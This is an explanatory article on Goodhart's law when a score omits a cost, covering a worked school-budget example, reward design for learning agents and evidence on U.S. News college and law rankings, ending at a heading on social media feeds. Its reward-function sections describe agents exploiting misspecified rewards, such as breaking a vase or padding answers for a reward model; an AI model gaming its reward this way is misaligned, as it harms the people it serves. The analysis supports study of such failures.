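# Goodhart effects when a score leaves out a cost, in rankings and reward design

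## How a score that ignores a cost can drive the cost up

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. Writers have since applied it to exam results, hospital targets, citation counts and the training of artificial intelligence. In one common form, a score leaves out a cost, meaning something people would rather have less of, such as expense or damage. If accepting more of that cost raises the score, anyone who works to raise the score tends to raise the cost too.

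The *proxy* is the score or objective that somebody optimises in place of the *true objective*, which is everything people want from the outcome, including low costs, whether or not anyone measures it. An *omitted cost* matters to the true objective but has no weight in the proxy. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how long competition, search or training pushes the proxy upward. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when that pressure makes the proxy and the true objective diverge.

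### What Goodhart and Strathern said

Goodhart made the remark while he was an adviser at the Bank of England, and he explains its background in *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). Around 1970 he had helped to estimate how much money people in Britain would want to hold, given their incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used this as one argument for giving up direct limits on bank lending. A new policy followed in 1971. Broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing bank deposits, then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation failed within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the policy change itself. It freed banks to compete for deposits, and they offered such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back.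 Narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred as its main measure, continued to match the predictions. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart made this observation at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. The usual wording is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". When Goodhart recalled it in 1997, he worded it slightly differently, with a government relying on the regularity, and called it a jocular footnote. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales in April predict weddings in June and perhaps births a year or so later. The correlation is real, but a government that restricted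 ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

The better-known version came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published a very similar sentence as "Goodhart's law" the year before. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

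Strathern's sentence is broader than Goodhart's. Goodhart was describing a forecasting relationship that fails when a government relies on it, and the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that someone in his job could hardly have opposed targets in general. Neither was talking about costs. A degree class that nearly everyone gets is uninformative, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. A cost rises only under a more specific condition, which a small invented example can show.

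### A school with a budget of 100

Suppose a school's place in a league table depends on a score equal to ten times the square root of its spending. The square root stands for diminishing returns: the first units of money improve teaching a great deal and later ones improve it less. The school can spend at most 100 units. Students pay for all of it through their fees, so each unit the school spends costs them one unit. Suppose also that a point of score is worth exactly one unit to students. The score is then an honest measure of what they receive, and the only thing missing from it is what they pay. With *x* for spending:

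score = 10√*x*

net benefit to students = 10√*x* − *x*

The score is the proxy, the net benefit is the true objective, and *x* is the omitted cost.

Another unit of spending raises the school's score by about 5/√*x* points, which is 2.5 points when the school spends 4 units and half a point when it spends 100. The gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so managers who care only about the league table always have a reason to spend more, and they stop only at the ceiling. The school then spends 100, scores 100, and leaves its students with a net benefit of 0, the same as if there were no school.

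An extra unit of spending is worthwhile for the students only if it brings in more than the one unit it costs. This is true while 5/√*x* is greater than 1, so spending must be below 25. At 25, the score is 50 and the net benefit reaches its maximum of 25.

| Spending (and cost to students) | Score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 9 | 30 | 21 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 49 | 70 | 21 |
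| 64 | 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

Up to a spending level of 25, a school with a higher score always serves its students better, so an observer who had seen only schools in that range could reasonably rank schools by score. Past 25, schools with higher scores serve their students worse. Spending equals the score squared divided by 100, so the students' benefit is score − score²/100, which rises until the score reaches 50, where spending is 25, and then falls.

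Some of the rise in cost is worthwhile. Between 0 and 25, the students' bill goes up by 25 units, and they are glad to pay it. If the ceiling had been 25, a manager who cared only about the league table would have made the same choice as one who cared only about the students. The harm comes from the last 75 units, which buy only 50 points of score. It involves no cheating or faulty measurement, since every point reflects a real improvement in teaching. Only the ceiling limits the harm. With a ceiling of 144, the school would spend 144 and score 120, leaving its students 24 units worse off than if there were no school.

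### Three routes to a higher cost

In the school example, spending more money raises the score. The league table counts the results of that spending but leaves out its cost, so schools that compete for rank have a reason to spend more. The more each extra unit of spending raises the score, the faster competition will drive spending up.

A cost can also rise because someone takes resources away from whatever the score leaves out. If the same school has 100 hours of teaching to divide between mathematics and music, and each subject is worth ten times the square root of its hours, an even split yields about 71 in each subject, or 141 in all. If the league table counts only mathematics, the managers will move every hour there. The score then rises from 71 to 100, while the total falls from 141 to 100. The cost is the lost music lessons, which don't appear on anyone's bill. A theorem by Zhuang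 and Hadfield-Menell generalises this kind of displacement. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), it shows that leaving some preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic when resources are used optimally.

A score can also let a cost rise by drawing away the attention that used to hold it down. Suppose families must buy a uniform from a supplier the school has chosen. A more expensive blazer does nothing for exam results, so managers focused on the score never compare prices, and the supplier, who gains from higher prices, charges a little more each year.

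A machine can neglect a cost too. In the LessWrong post *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Vika (2019) describes a proxy that is "flat in certain dimensions", meaning that some changes don't affect the score. For example, if an agent's objective has no term for whether a vase stays intact, plans that break the vase can tie for the top score with plans that spare it. The top-scoring plans far outnumber the plans a person would be happy with, so an agent that picks any top-scoring plan may well pick a bad one.

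The blazer example also shows that leaving a cost out of the score is not enough to make it rise. If the supplier had no interest in charging more, the price would stay the same however hard the managers chased the league table. Pressure to raise the score can even reduce an omitted cost. The score has no term for teachers' ill health, but classes learn less when their teacher is away, so managers who want a higher score have a reason to keep the staff well. The effect depends on how the score responds to the cost when everything else stays the same. Pressure on the score pushes the cost up if a higher cost raises the score, and down if a higher cost lowers it. If the cost doesn't affect the score, other forces determine the cost.

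A score that leaves out a harm can end up rewarding it. For example, a robot might be scored on how fast it crosses a room, but not on whether it breaks a vase in its way. If a path around the vase is just as short, the two paths score the same, and even a very slight preference for intact vases would make the robot go around. If the detour takes two seconds longer, breaking the vase raises the score, and a slight preference may no longer be enough to prevent it.

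### Reward functions

For a machine that learns by trial and error, the proxy is usually a *reward function*, a rule that gives the agent a number for what it does. Training adjusts the agent to make the total as large as possible. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the basic loop, in which the agent sends out an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the exchange repeats. In one version the paper discusses, the programmers press a button whenever the agent does something they like.

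A reward function is also a proxy, but its omissions are more complete than a league table's. A rule that awards one point for each parcel delivered gives zero weight to the furniture, the floor, the noise and the electricity bill. Someone hired to move parcels would already assume that they shouldn't knock things over. An agent that starts from nothing and learns only from the reward has no such assumptions, so whatever the designer forgot to include has no influence on what it learns. The school's managers, by contrast, may know exactly what the students are paying, but competition still pushes them to chase the score.

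Instead of writing the rule by hand, designers can train a second model, called a reward model, on people's judgements of quality and use its output as the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of how this can go wrong. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting hard on its output will then produce longer answers that are no better. The cost is the reader's time. Unlike the proxy in the school example, this one does give length a weight, but it rewards length when it should penalise it.

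### Costs that the score counts as merits

A *rewarded cost* is a cost that raises an outcome's score on the proxy, usually because the cost once went together with something good. Long answers were often informative, for example, and well-funded schools often taught well. A single college ranking can ignore one cost and reward another if it leaves out tuition and counts spending per student as a sign of quality.

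In the original school example, the difference is easy to miss. If the score also adds half a point for every unit spent, on the theory that generous spending indicates a good school, the managers still spend 100. The only change is that they have a stronger incentive to spend, because the hundredth unit now raises the score by a full point instead of half a point.

The difference between omitting cost and rewarding it is clearest when extra spending no longer improves teaching. Suppose teaching stops improving after the school has spent 49 units, so the ordinary score stays at 70 however much more it spends. If the score merely omits cost, the managers gain nothing from the 50th unit. They might waste money through neglect, but the league table gives them no reason to. If the score also adds half a point per unit spent, spending 49 units earns 94.5 and spending 100 earns 120. The managers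 then have a reason to spend the remaining 51 units on anything, even marble floors, because spending raises the score whatever it buys.

So when the compilers of a ranking stop rewarding a cost by removing it from the score, the score then ignores that cost. This helps if the extra money wasn't improving results, but spending stays at the maximum if money still improves them, as in the original school.

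### Four variants of Goodhart's law

People use Goodhart's name for several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give the most widely used classification in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four ways this can happen.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, picking the cases with the highest proxy also selects partly for noise. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest team won't be as good as its height suggests.

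*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can handle, so its readings predict damage well on ordinary days but not in the most severe storms. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime and distinguish it from *model insufficiency*, in which the measure was always a simplification, accurate enough only in the range where people had checked it.

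*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts on a proxy that does not cause the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella hoping to make it rain.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

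Demski and Garrabrant suggest that these failures tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A proxy that works under mild optimisation may therefore still fail under stronger optimisation.

### Where an omitted cost belongs

Vika's post classes side effects as extremal Goodhart by model insufficiency. Side effects are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require and its reward does not account for. The school example seems to fit this category. Its students' benefit is score − score²/100. At a score of 20, the squared term subtracts only 4 units, so someone who had studied only low-spending schools could drop it with little loss of accuracy. At a score of 100, it subtracts 100 units and leaves no benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant describe nearly the same problem in machine learning,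 where a modeller leaves out the higher-order terms of a polynomial because they are small in the observed data, and selection then moves to where they are large.

However, the match is weaker than it looks. In Vika's account of side effects, the outcome people want is still among the top-scoring ones, and the proxy merely fails to separate it from worse outcomes with the same score. That describes neglect, but it doesn't describe the school, where the best outcome for students scores 50 and the top score is 100. The school also doesn't fit the post's neighbouring category, specification gaming, in which the intended behaviour is at least a local peak of the proxy, scoring higher than anything close to it. Spending 25 isn't a local peak, because spending one more unit always raises the score. The post's two categories therefore leave out the case where increasing the cost always raises the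 score, which is also the case with the steadiest incentive to increase it.

Another difficulty is that the extremal variant suggests somebody made a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant's "regulator", their word for whoever sets the measure, works from incomplete knowledge, but the compilers of a league table may know the exact fees and leave them out because they set out to rank teaching. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for a measure chosen for its simplicity, so the category can be stretched to cover this case. Still, more data, the natural remedy for an insufficient model, would not help the students here.

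The regressional variant could also describe the school, because on Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, and in the school that difference is the cost. The trouble is that their simple model treats the difference as random noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) does the same, and works out how bad the regressional case can get. It calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. In its main model, the gap between measure and goal is independent of the goal, and the result depends on how often very large gaps occur. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options fades extremely slowly, but if they follow a power law, which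 makes huge gaps much more common, the correlation can turn negative. By the paper's estimate, even a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 can become counterproductive for anyone who selects more narrowly than about the top 14 per cent.

The school example shows the strong version without any randomness. Above a score of 50, each additional point leaves students worse off, because the gap between score and benefit grows with the score. The blazer example departs from the regressional model in the opposite way. The blazer's price is part of the gap between the score and what families want, but if prices are unrelated to exam results, a family that picks the top-scoring school is no more likely to end up with an expensive blazer. Whether selecting for a high score also selects for a high cost depends on how the two are related, which can't be determined from the size of the gap.

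The adversarial variant applies when people are the ones optimising the metric. A school has its own goals, and a league table gives it another. Manheim and Garrabrant call the relevant subtype the non-causal cobra effect. A regulator's incentive makes an agent care about the metric, and the agent's own efforts then produce an extremal effect or make a regressional one worse. This doesn't require deception. On this reading, a school that responds to a league table by spending up to the ceiling would count as adversarial, while a program that maximised the same formula over the same range would count as extremal, although the students' bill is 100 in both cases.

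## University rankings that left out the price

The American magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked colleges since 1983. Critics say its formula gave real colleges the same incentive as the invented school with a budget of 100, because it counted much of what money can buy and ignored what students pay. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made the best-known version of this argument in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). She is right about the incentive, and there is fairly good evidence that ranked colleges spent more because of it. The evidence that the rankings caused much of the rise in tuition is considerably weaker.

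### How U.S. News built its formula

The magazine was struggling when it produced its first rankings, which it based on polls asking university presidents which colleges were best. Stanford ranked first among national universities and Amherst among liberal arts colleges, which are mostly small and focus on teaching undergraduates. Readers liked the list, but many administrators thought it unfair and told the magazine to look at the data.

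The editors could not measure how much students learned, so they looked for figures that seemed to go with a good education. They used admission test scores, students per teacher, acceptance rates, the share of students who returned for a second year, graduation rates, and the share of living alumni who donated. The first ranking of this kind appeared in 1988. Figures like these made up about three quarters of the score, and the opinions of college officials made up the rest.

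The U.S. News formula left out tuition and fees. O'Neil suggests that the editors needed a ranking readers would believe, which meant one with Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and Yale at the top. Those universities were expensive, so if a high price had counted against a college, cheaper colleges might have overtaken famous ones and readers might have stopped trusting the list. O'Neil asks her readers to imagine themselves in the editors' place and doesn't cite any editor who reasoned this way, so the motive is a guess. *The Impact of U.S. News & World Report College Rankings* (Monks and Ehrenberg, 1999) confirms the omission, since neither tuition nor student debt is among the sixteen variables it lists for the 1997 edition.

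### O'Neil's argument

O'Neil's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A college's rank affects its fortunes. When a college slips, good students and professors avoid it and alumni give less, so its managers work hard to rise.
2. To rise, a college has to do better on about fifteen measures, and most of the ways to do that cost money.
3. A college that charges more has more money to spend on those measures, and it loses no points for charging more.
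4. Colleges therefore had a reason to raise their prices, and tuition climbed.

The competition never ends, because a college that improves can still fall if its rivals improve faster. Texas Christian University (TCU) dropped from 97th to 113th in the three years to 2008, although its chancellor insisted it was improving on every indicator. TCU responded with a fundraising drive that had brought in $434 million by 2009. It spent $100 million of its campus improvement budget on the central mall and a new student union, and put more money into its football team, which went undefeated in 2010. Applications tend to rise when a college's team wins, and a college with more applicants can reject more of them, which improved its score. By 2015, TCU had risen to 76th.

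The TCU example supports the claim that colleges spend heavily to climb the rankings, and O'Neil accepts that the spending may well have made TCU a better university. It is weaker evidence for the claim about tuition, because donors supplied much of the money.

According to O'Neil, the cost of higher education rose by more than 500 per cent between 1985 and 2013, nearly four times the rate of inflation. A 500 per cent rise makes a price six times as high, and general prices more than doubled over the same years, so the real cost of college rose to a little over two and a half times its 1985 level.

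O'Neil only partly blames the rankings for this. She writes that American society had come to see a college education as essential, and a degree from a highly ranked college as a route to power and privilege. On her account, the rankings drew their influence from those beliefs. This is a significant concession, because if families will pay almost anything for a prestigious degree, colleges can raise their prices whether or not a magazine's ranking counts tuition.

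### Points for spending

O'Neil's list of measures leaves out educational spending per student, the measure most directly related to cost. In the 1997 formula that Monks and Ehrenberg describe, U.S. News counted average spending per student as "financial resources", worth 10 per cent of the score. Another 20 per cent went to "faculty resources", which included professors' average pay. The formula left out the price to students but rewarded the college's own spending, so a college that found a way to teach equally well for less money would have lost points.

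The higher-education scholar Robert Kelchen argued in *Burning Money on the Quad?* (2013) that a ranking which gives 10 per cent of its weight to spending is bound to push up the cost of college. He understood the magazine, including Robert Morse, who has long run the rankings, to be arguing that the rankings measure academic quality and that extra spending can improve it. Kelchen replied that spending raises costs even when it goes on something worthwhile, and that much of it may do nothing for undergraduates. Some universities, for example, spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research.

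Morse's defence works as long as an extra dollar improves teaching by more than a dollar's worth. But the formula already gave credit for results through graduation and retention rates, so a separate term for spending added points for the money itself, even when it achieved nothing.

Other measures could encourage waste too. Monks and Ehrenberg give the example of a college that hires more fundraisers to increase the share of alumni who donate. The formula counted that share, so the hiring could raise the college's rank even if the new staff cost more than they brought in.

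The invented school charged its students for everything it spent, but an American college can also draw on its endowment, donors, research grants or state funding. A formula that rewards spending could therefore lead colleges to spend more without charging students more. To test O'Neil's argument, researchers need to find out whether the rankings raised spending and, if so, whether students paid for it.

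### Spending at ranked and unranked colleges

*The Functions and Dysfunctions of College Rankings* (Kim, 2018) examined the effect of rankings on spending. For years, U.S. News gave individual ranks only to the colleges near the top and listed the others alphabetically within broad tiers. It ranked 25 colleges in each category at first, about 50 from 1995, and about 120 from 2003. Colleges just below the cutoff were in the same magazine and the same market, but they had no published rank to defend.

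Kim used difference-in-differences, comparing how spending changed at colleges with a numerical rank and at colleges without one. If spending in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any extra growth at the colleges with a numerical rank is the effect of the rank. Kim found that a numerical rank increased total spending per full-time-equivalent student by about $4,291 at national universities and $3,314 at liberal arts colleges. For a national university with 10,000 full-time-equivalent students, that would be about $43 million a year.

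Spending on instruction rose most. Colleges also spent more on student services and academic support, and on some activities outside education. A good part of the money in Kim's study apparently went on teaching, whereas O'Neil emphasises luxury dormitories and gyms with climbing walls. So some of the extra cost may have been worth paying, as it was for the first 25 units at the invented school.

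The design's weak point is its assumption that spending in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Colleges near the top are richer, and their spending might have grown faster even if U.S. News had never given them numbered ranks. Kim controlled for each college's endowment and total revenue, and the results barely changed. This makes wealth a less likely explanation, but it also makes the link to tuition harder to defend, because total revenue includes tuition. If the numbered colleges had paid for their extra spending by charging students more, controlling for revenue should have shrunk the estimate.

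Some discussions of the rankings also mention *The Power of Attention* (Jin and Whalley, 2007), which has a similar design. According to its catalogue entry, Jin and Whalley asked for the paper's removal, so it shouldn't count as evidence either way. *The Power of Attention* reported that public colleges spent 3.2 per cent more per student once U.S. News included them, with state governments covering the cost and tuition "not responsive at all".

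### Changes in rank and changes in price

Monks and Ehrenberg related each year's prices at 30 selective private colleges to each college's rank from the previous autumn. Nearly all the colleges were in the top 25 of their category, and the study covered the classes entering from 1988 to 1998. They controlled for endowment per student, fixed differences between colleges, and anything that affected all the colleges in the same year.

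Some changes in rank had little to do with quality. U.S. News revised its methods from time to time, and a college could move a long way in a single year. Bryn Mawr, for example, fell from 5th in 1989 to 23rd in 1990. This helps the study because a college is unlikely to get that much worse in a year, so any response to such a fall is probably a response to the ranking itself.

Monks and Ehrenberg estimate that a college that fell ten places cut its posted tuition by only about 0.1 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage points. The average price after financial aid fell more, by about 4 per cent for students who received aid based on need and about 3 per cent for all students together. Colleges that slipped in the rankings gave larger grants and seem to have expected students to contribute a little less through loans and campus jobs. Colleges that rose could offer less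 generous aid. Monks and Ehrenberg suggest that colleges avoid cutting their posted prices because families may take a low price as a sign of low quality.

This result doesn't refute O'Neil's argument, because the study could not have detected the effect she describes. Suppose the rankings led all 30 colleges to raise tuition by an extra 2 per cent every year. The gaps between them would stay the same in percentage terms, and the statistical model would attribute the whole increase to the passing of time. Comparing colleges with each other can show whether a college's position affects its price, but not whether the competition as a whole makes all of them more expensive.

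The study does support the first step of O'Neil's argument, that colleges had reason to seek a higher rank. A college that rose ten places could lower its acceptance rate by about 4 percentage points, and the share of accepted students who enrolled rose by about 1.7 points. It also collected more money from students on aid. The ranking formula counted both rates, so a rise in one year made it easier to keep the new position in the next.

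### Colleges that raised prices after a fall

The management scholars Noah Askin and Matthew Bothner studied private colleges in the U.S. News rankings from 2005 to 2012. Nearly all colleges raise tuition every year, but those that fell below the range of ranks they aspired to then raised their posted tuition by more than expected. The study's abstract appears in Social Science Space's *Status Update* (2016).

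Askin and Bothner call this the "Chivas Regal" strategy. In a story popular among marketers, the makers of that Scotch whisky doubled its price without changing the drink, and sales doubled. The strategy can work when buyers can't judge quality in advance and use price as a clue to it. Students choosing a college are in that position, since they can't know what four years there will be like.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Rising Colleges Fees*, Askin says the two researchers tested a simpler explanation, that the colleges raised fees to pay for fixing whatever had hurt their rank. If so, the colleges might have spent the extra revenue on more teachers per student or larger grants, and they would probably have asked alumni for more donations too. The colleges didn't appear to seek more from alumni, and the results pointed towards signalling instead. An INSEAD press release, *Declining US colleges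 adopt 'Chivas Regal strategy' of raising fees*, adds that the colleges didn't put equivalent sums into better services.

O'Neil argues that colleges raise prices because the money buys things the formula counts. Here, the high price itself is supposed to make the college look better. The formula still has no term for price, but applicants may take a high price as a sign of quality, and their choices affect how selective the college can be. For these colleges, a high price therefore worked a little like something the formula rewarded, even though no editor had decided to reward it.

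In The EvoLLLution's interview *How Effective Is Chivas Regal Pricing In Higher Education?*, Askin estimated that the strategy would raise a college only one or two places over the following few years, and he doubted that even this gain would last unless the college also improved what it offered.

This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Monks and Ehrenberg, because the two studies observed different colleges. Askin and Bothner analysed more than 400, and the effect was largely confined to those ranked somewhat below 50th. Only one college in the top 50 fell substantially during the whole period, so the study provides very little evidence about the elite group that Monks and Ehrenberg followed. The effect was also stronger at colleges that appealed to many kinds of applicant and whose closest rivals were already expensive. It can't explain why prices rose almost everywhere, because it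 was limited to colleges that had just fallen sharply.

### Posted prices and what students pay

Both studies depend on the difference between a college's posted price and the price after aid. O'Neil's 500 per cent figure leaves out discounts and their growth. The economists Gordon and Hedlund use net tuition, the posted price minus the grants a college gives from its own funds, whether for need or merit. At selective private research universities, net tuition rose by about half after inflation between 1987 and 2010, from $15,500 to $23,700. That is a large increase, but far smaller than posted prices alone would suggest.

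Public teaching colleges at the other end of the system admit most of their applicants, and few can hope for a high national rank. Yet their net tuition rose by about 140 per cent over the same period, from $2,700 to $6,400. The selective private universities raised theirs by more than twice as many dollars, as O'Neil's argument would predict, but by a smaller percentage. Competition for a place near the top of the U.S. News list is unlikely to explain the steep rise at the public colleges.

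Lapovsky, in *New Insights on Tuition Resets*, reports that most colleges have raised their posted prices by 2 to 5 per cent a year, but that recent increases have brought in little or no extra net revenue per student. The colleges hand back most of the increase as discounts. Some have therefore considered a "tuition reset", in which a college openly cuts its posted price.

This is a problem for O'Neil's third step, because a price rise that brings in no money can't pay for better facilities or more professors. Such a rise fits better with the idea that colleges use the posted price as a signal, although a college may also post a high price so that it can charge the full amount to the few families willing to pay it. When discounts vary from one student to another, average net revenue can stay flat while some students pay much more than before.

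### Other explanations for rising tuition

Economists have proposed several other causes of rising tuition. When a state cuts its support for public colleges, the colleges can make up the loss by charging students more. When graduates' wages rise relative to other workers', families will pay more for a degree. Federal grants and loans may also let colleges raise prices, since students can cover part of the increase with public money. Researchers haven't agreed on how much each cause contributed.

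These other causes of rising tuition don't rule out a role for rankings. If a degree becomes more valuable, for example, families have more reason to care which college they choose, and a published list makes that choice look simple. Rankings could then direct money towards colleges that could already charge more. But the timing is weak evidence that rankings raised tuition, because U.S. News began ranking colleges in the same decade that several other pressures on tuition were building, and a graph of rising prices would look much the same whichever cause mattered most.

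Kim's result remains the best evidence for O'Neil's view. Colleges with a numerical rank spent several thousand dollars more per student than similar colleges without one. It is still unclear how much of that spending raised the price students paid after aid, and the studies of price provide no evidence that rankings caused nearly all of the rise since 1985.

### Law schools and the price of rank

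U.S. News has ranked law schools annually since 1990, using a separate formula. *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* (Stake and Alexeev, 2015) lists the formula's factors, which include spending per student on education and on other things, the number of students per teacher, and the size of the library, but not tuition. According to Above the Law's *Law Schools With the Most Profligate Spending Will Still Be Favored* (2013), spending per student had a weight of 9.75 per cent, and financial aid per student had another 1.5 per cent.

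The US Government Accountability Office's *Higher Education* (2009) examined why law school had become so expensive. Congress had asked in particular about accreditation, the process by which the American Bar Association approves law schools. Officials interviewed at 22 law schools said the main causes of rising costs were a move towards more hands-on teaching and competition for higher rankings. They thought accreditation played a minor part. Officials at public law schools also blamed cuts in state funding.

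The ABA Journal's *GAO Puts Blame on US News Rankings for High Law School Tuition* explains that law schools competing for rank may pay more to attract the best professors and offer a wider range of courses to attract the best students. The US News formula also rewarded spending per student, as well as low student-teacher ratios and library resources, which both cost money.

Morse disputed the finding in a reply quoted in TaxProf Blog's *U.S. News*. He objected that the GAO had relied on very few insiders, and that law schools should take more responsibility for their own decisions. He also thought the GAO had underrated accreditation, which sets many standards for faculty and buildings, and had overlooked two other causes. Many universities, he said, treat their law schools as "cash cows" and spend part of the law students' tuition elsewhere on campus. Law was also a popular profession with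 high starting salaries, so schools met little resistance when they raised prices.

The objection about the sample is fair. The GAO chose the 22 schools for variety rather than at random, so their officials' views can't be taken to represent all 211 law schools. Officials also have an obvious reason to blame a magazine for their prices, although U.S. News has an equally obvious reason to deny it. Even so, an administrator who says that rankings push up costs is making an unflattering admission of having chased rankings. The point about cash cows also matters, because if a university diverts law tuition to other departments, students can pay more without the law school spending more on them, and the formula's reward for spending doesn't explain that part of the bill.

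The GAO's own figures allow a rough check. They show the average annual growth in tuition and fees from 1995–96 to 2007–08, after inflation, for four kinds of professional school:

| | Public, in-state | Public, out-of-state | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 7.2% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Medicine | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Dentistry | 7.0% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Veterinary medicine | 4.0% | 4.2% | 1.6% |

Law tuition grew faster than tuition in medicine and veterinary medicine. But dental tuition kept pace with law tuition at in-state public rates and outpaced it in the other two columns. Law school rankings can't have raised dental tuition. If the rankings made law school more expensive, they added to a rise that was also happening in other professions.

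Stake and Alexeev tested whether a law school's own rank affected its tuition. They left out schools that charged less than $10,000 a year because they thought many of these kept prices low on purpose. Among schools that had never made the top 40, a better rank was followed by higher tuition. Among schools in the top 40, the estimate was about the same size but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A simpler statistical model found only a weak effect for the lower-ranked schools and no clear effect for all schools together.

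They suggest that administrators who see their school rise believe they can charge more for it. In the Chivas Regal pattern, by contrast, a fall leads to a higher price, though both could happen in different schools at different times. Like Monks and Ehrenberg, Stake and Alexeev measured the reward for rising in the rankings, but neither study measured how competition affected the general level of prices.

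### Figures that outsiders could not check

According to Above the Law, spending and financial aid per student were the only data in the law school formula that U.S. News did not publish. Critics including the law professors Tom Bell and Ted Seto had long argued that law schools did most of their manipulation in these figures. When the rules for reporting graduates' jobs became stricter, most observers expected schools to manipulate the spending figures even more.

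Secrecy made this hard to prove, but a school could, for example, count a larger share of its university's heating and administration as its own spending. Its score would rise although it had bought nothing new, and students would pay no more. Inflated figures mislead applicants, but they harm students' finances less than really spending more to gain the same points, because the school would have to find that money somewhere.

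Stake and Alexeev point out that a false figure can keep helping a school after the year in which it is reported. A school that rises in the rankings attracts better students and gains a better reputation, and both feed into later scores. A false spending figure could also help directly in a second ranking, because U.S. News used each year's spending figure in two successive rankings.

In September 2013 an ABA task force on the future of legal education published a draft report that called on U.S. News to stop using expenditures in its rankings. Above the Law agreed, calling it perverse to reward maximum spending while tuition and student debt were soaring. The reform group Law School Transparency also held, in *Mitigating the Impact of U.S. News & World Report*, that the rankings directly increased the cost of legal education. In a separate reply to the ABA, reported in TaxProf Blog's *U.S.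 News Responds to ABA Report on Law School Rankings*, Morse accepted that the rankings had a large impact on law schools and their applicants.

### The boycott and the new law formula

The formula changed after some top-ranked schools refused to take part. In 2022 the law schools of Yale, Harvard and Georgetown, among others, withdrew. They objected, according to Georgetown University's summary, that the method went against the principles of legal education and the profession. Several medical schools and undergraduate colleges also withdrew.

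Early the next year, U.S. News wrote to the deans of the 188 law schools it then ranked. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The New Year Brings a New Formula for US News Law School* reports that the next ranking would give less weight to reputation surveys and stop counting spending per student, a measure that favoured the wealthiest schools. U.S. News made the changes partly in response to law schools' complaints about the old formula.

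This change removed the reward for spending itself, but law schools, like the invented school, still have a reason to spend wherever money improves their other scores.

The change also allows a better test, because U.S. News stopped rewarding law schools for spending but kept rewarding undergraduate colleges for it. If the reward mattered, law schools' spending growth should have slowed after 2023 relative to colleges' spending growth. Tuition would be a less reliable measure because it also depends on demand for law degrees and on how much the university takes for other departments.

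### Spending and debt in the college formula

In 2020, U.S. News added two measures of graduates' debt to its college formula as a partial substitute for price. Georgetown University reports that U.S. News made room for them by taking three percentage points from its measures of student excellence and two from alumni giving. There were no significant changes among the top colleges, so at this weight the debt measures did not upset the familiar order, which O'Neil said the editors worried would happen if they counted cost.

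U.S. News made larger changes in 2023. Kelchen (2023), in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, notes that the magazine had by then mostly stopped relying on data supplied by colleges. This makes some kinds of false reporting harder, but a college can still gain in the rankings from genuine spending.

According to Degreechoices, the 2025 edition based 8 per cent of a college's score on financial resources and 5 per cent on borrowers' debt. The weight on spending was only slightly below the 10 per cent used in 1997. The 2027 edition, published in September 2026, evaluated nearly 1,700 institutions on academic quality, student outcomes, faculty resources and other factors (Williams, 2026, *These are the top colleges, universities in the 2027 U.S. News rankings*).

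Under the 2025 weights, a college that spends more and covers it by charging more to students who borrow gains on the spending measure and loses on the debt measure. Its overall score could rise or fall, depending on how much each figure changes relative to other colleges' figures. If it instead charges more to families who can pay without a loan, its borrowers owe no more than before, and the higher price doesn't lower its ranking.

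## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Each time a user opens a social media app, the platform ranks posts for that user. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted *engagement*, which covers clicks, likes, replies, reposts and time spent watching. On Twitter, this kind of ranking showed people political posts that were angrier and less wanted than those in a newest-first list. But when researchers switched such rankings off for weeks or months, people's political attitudes barely changed.

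### How a feed ranker works

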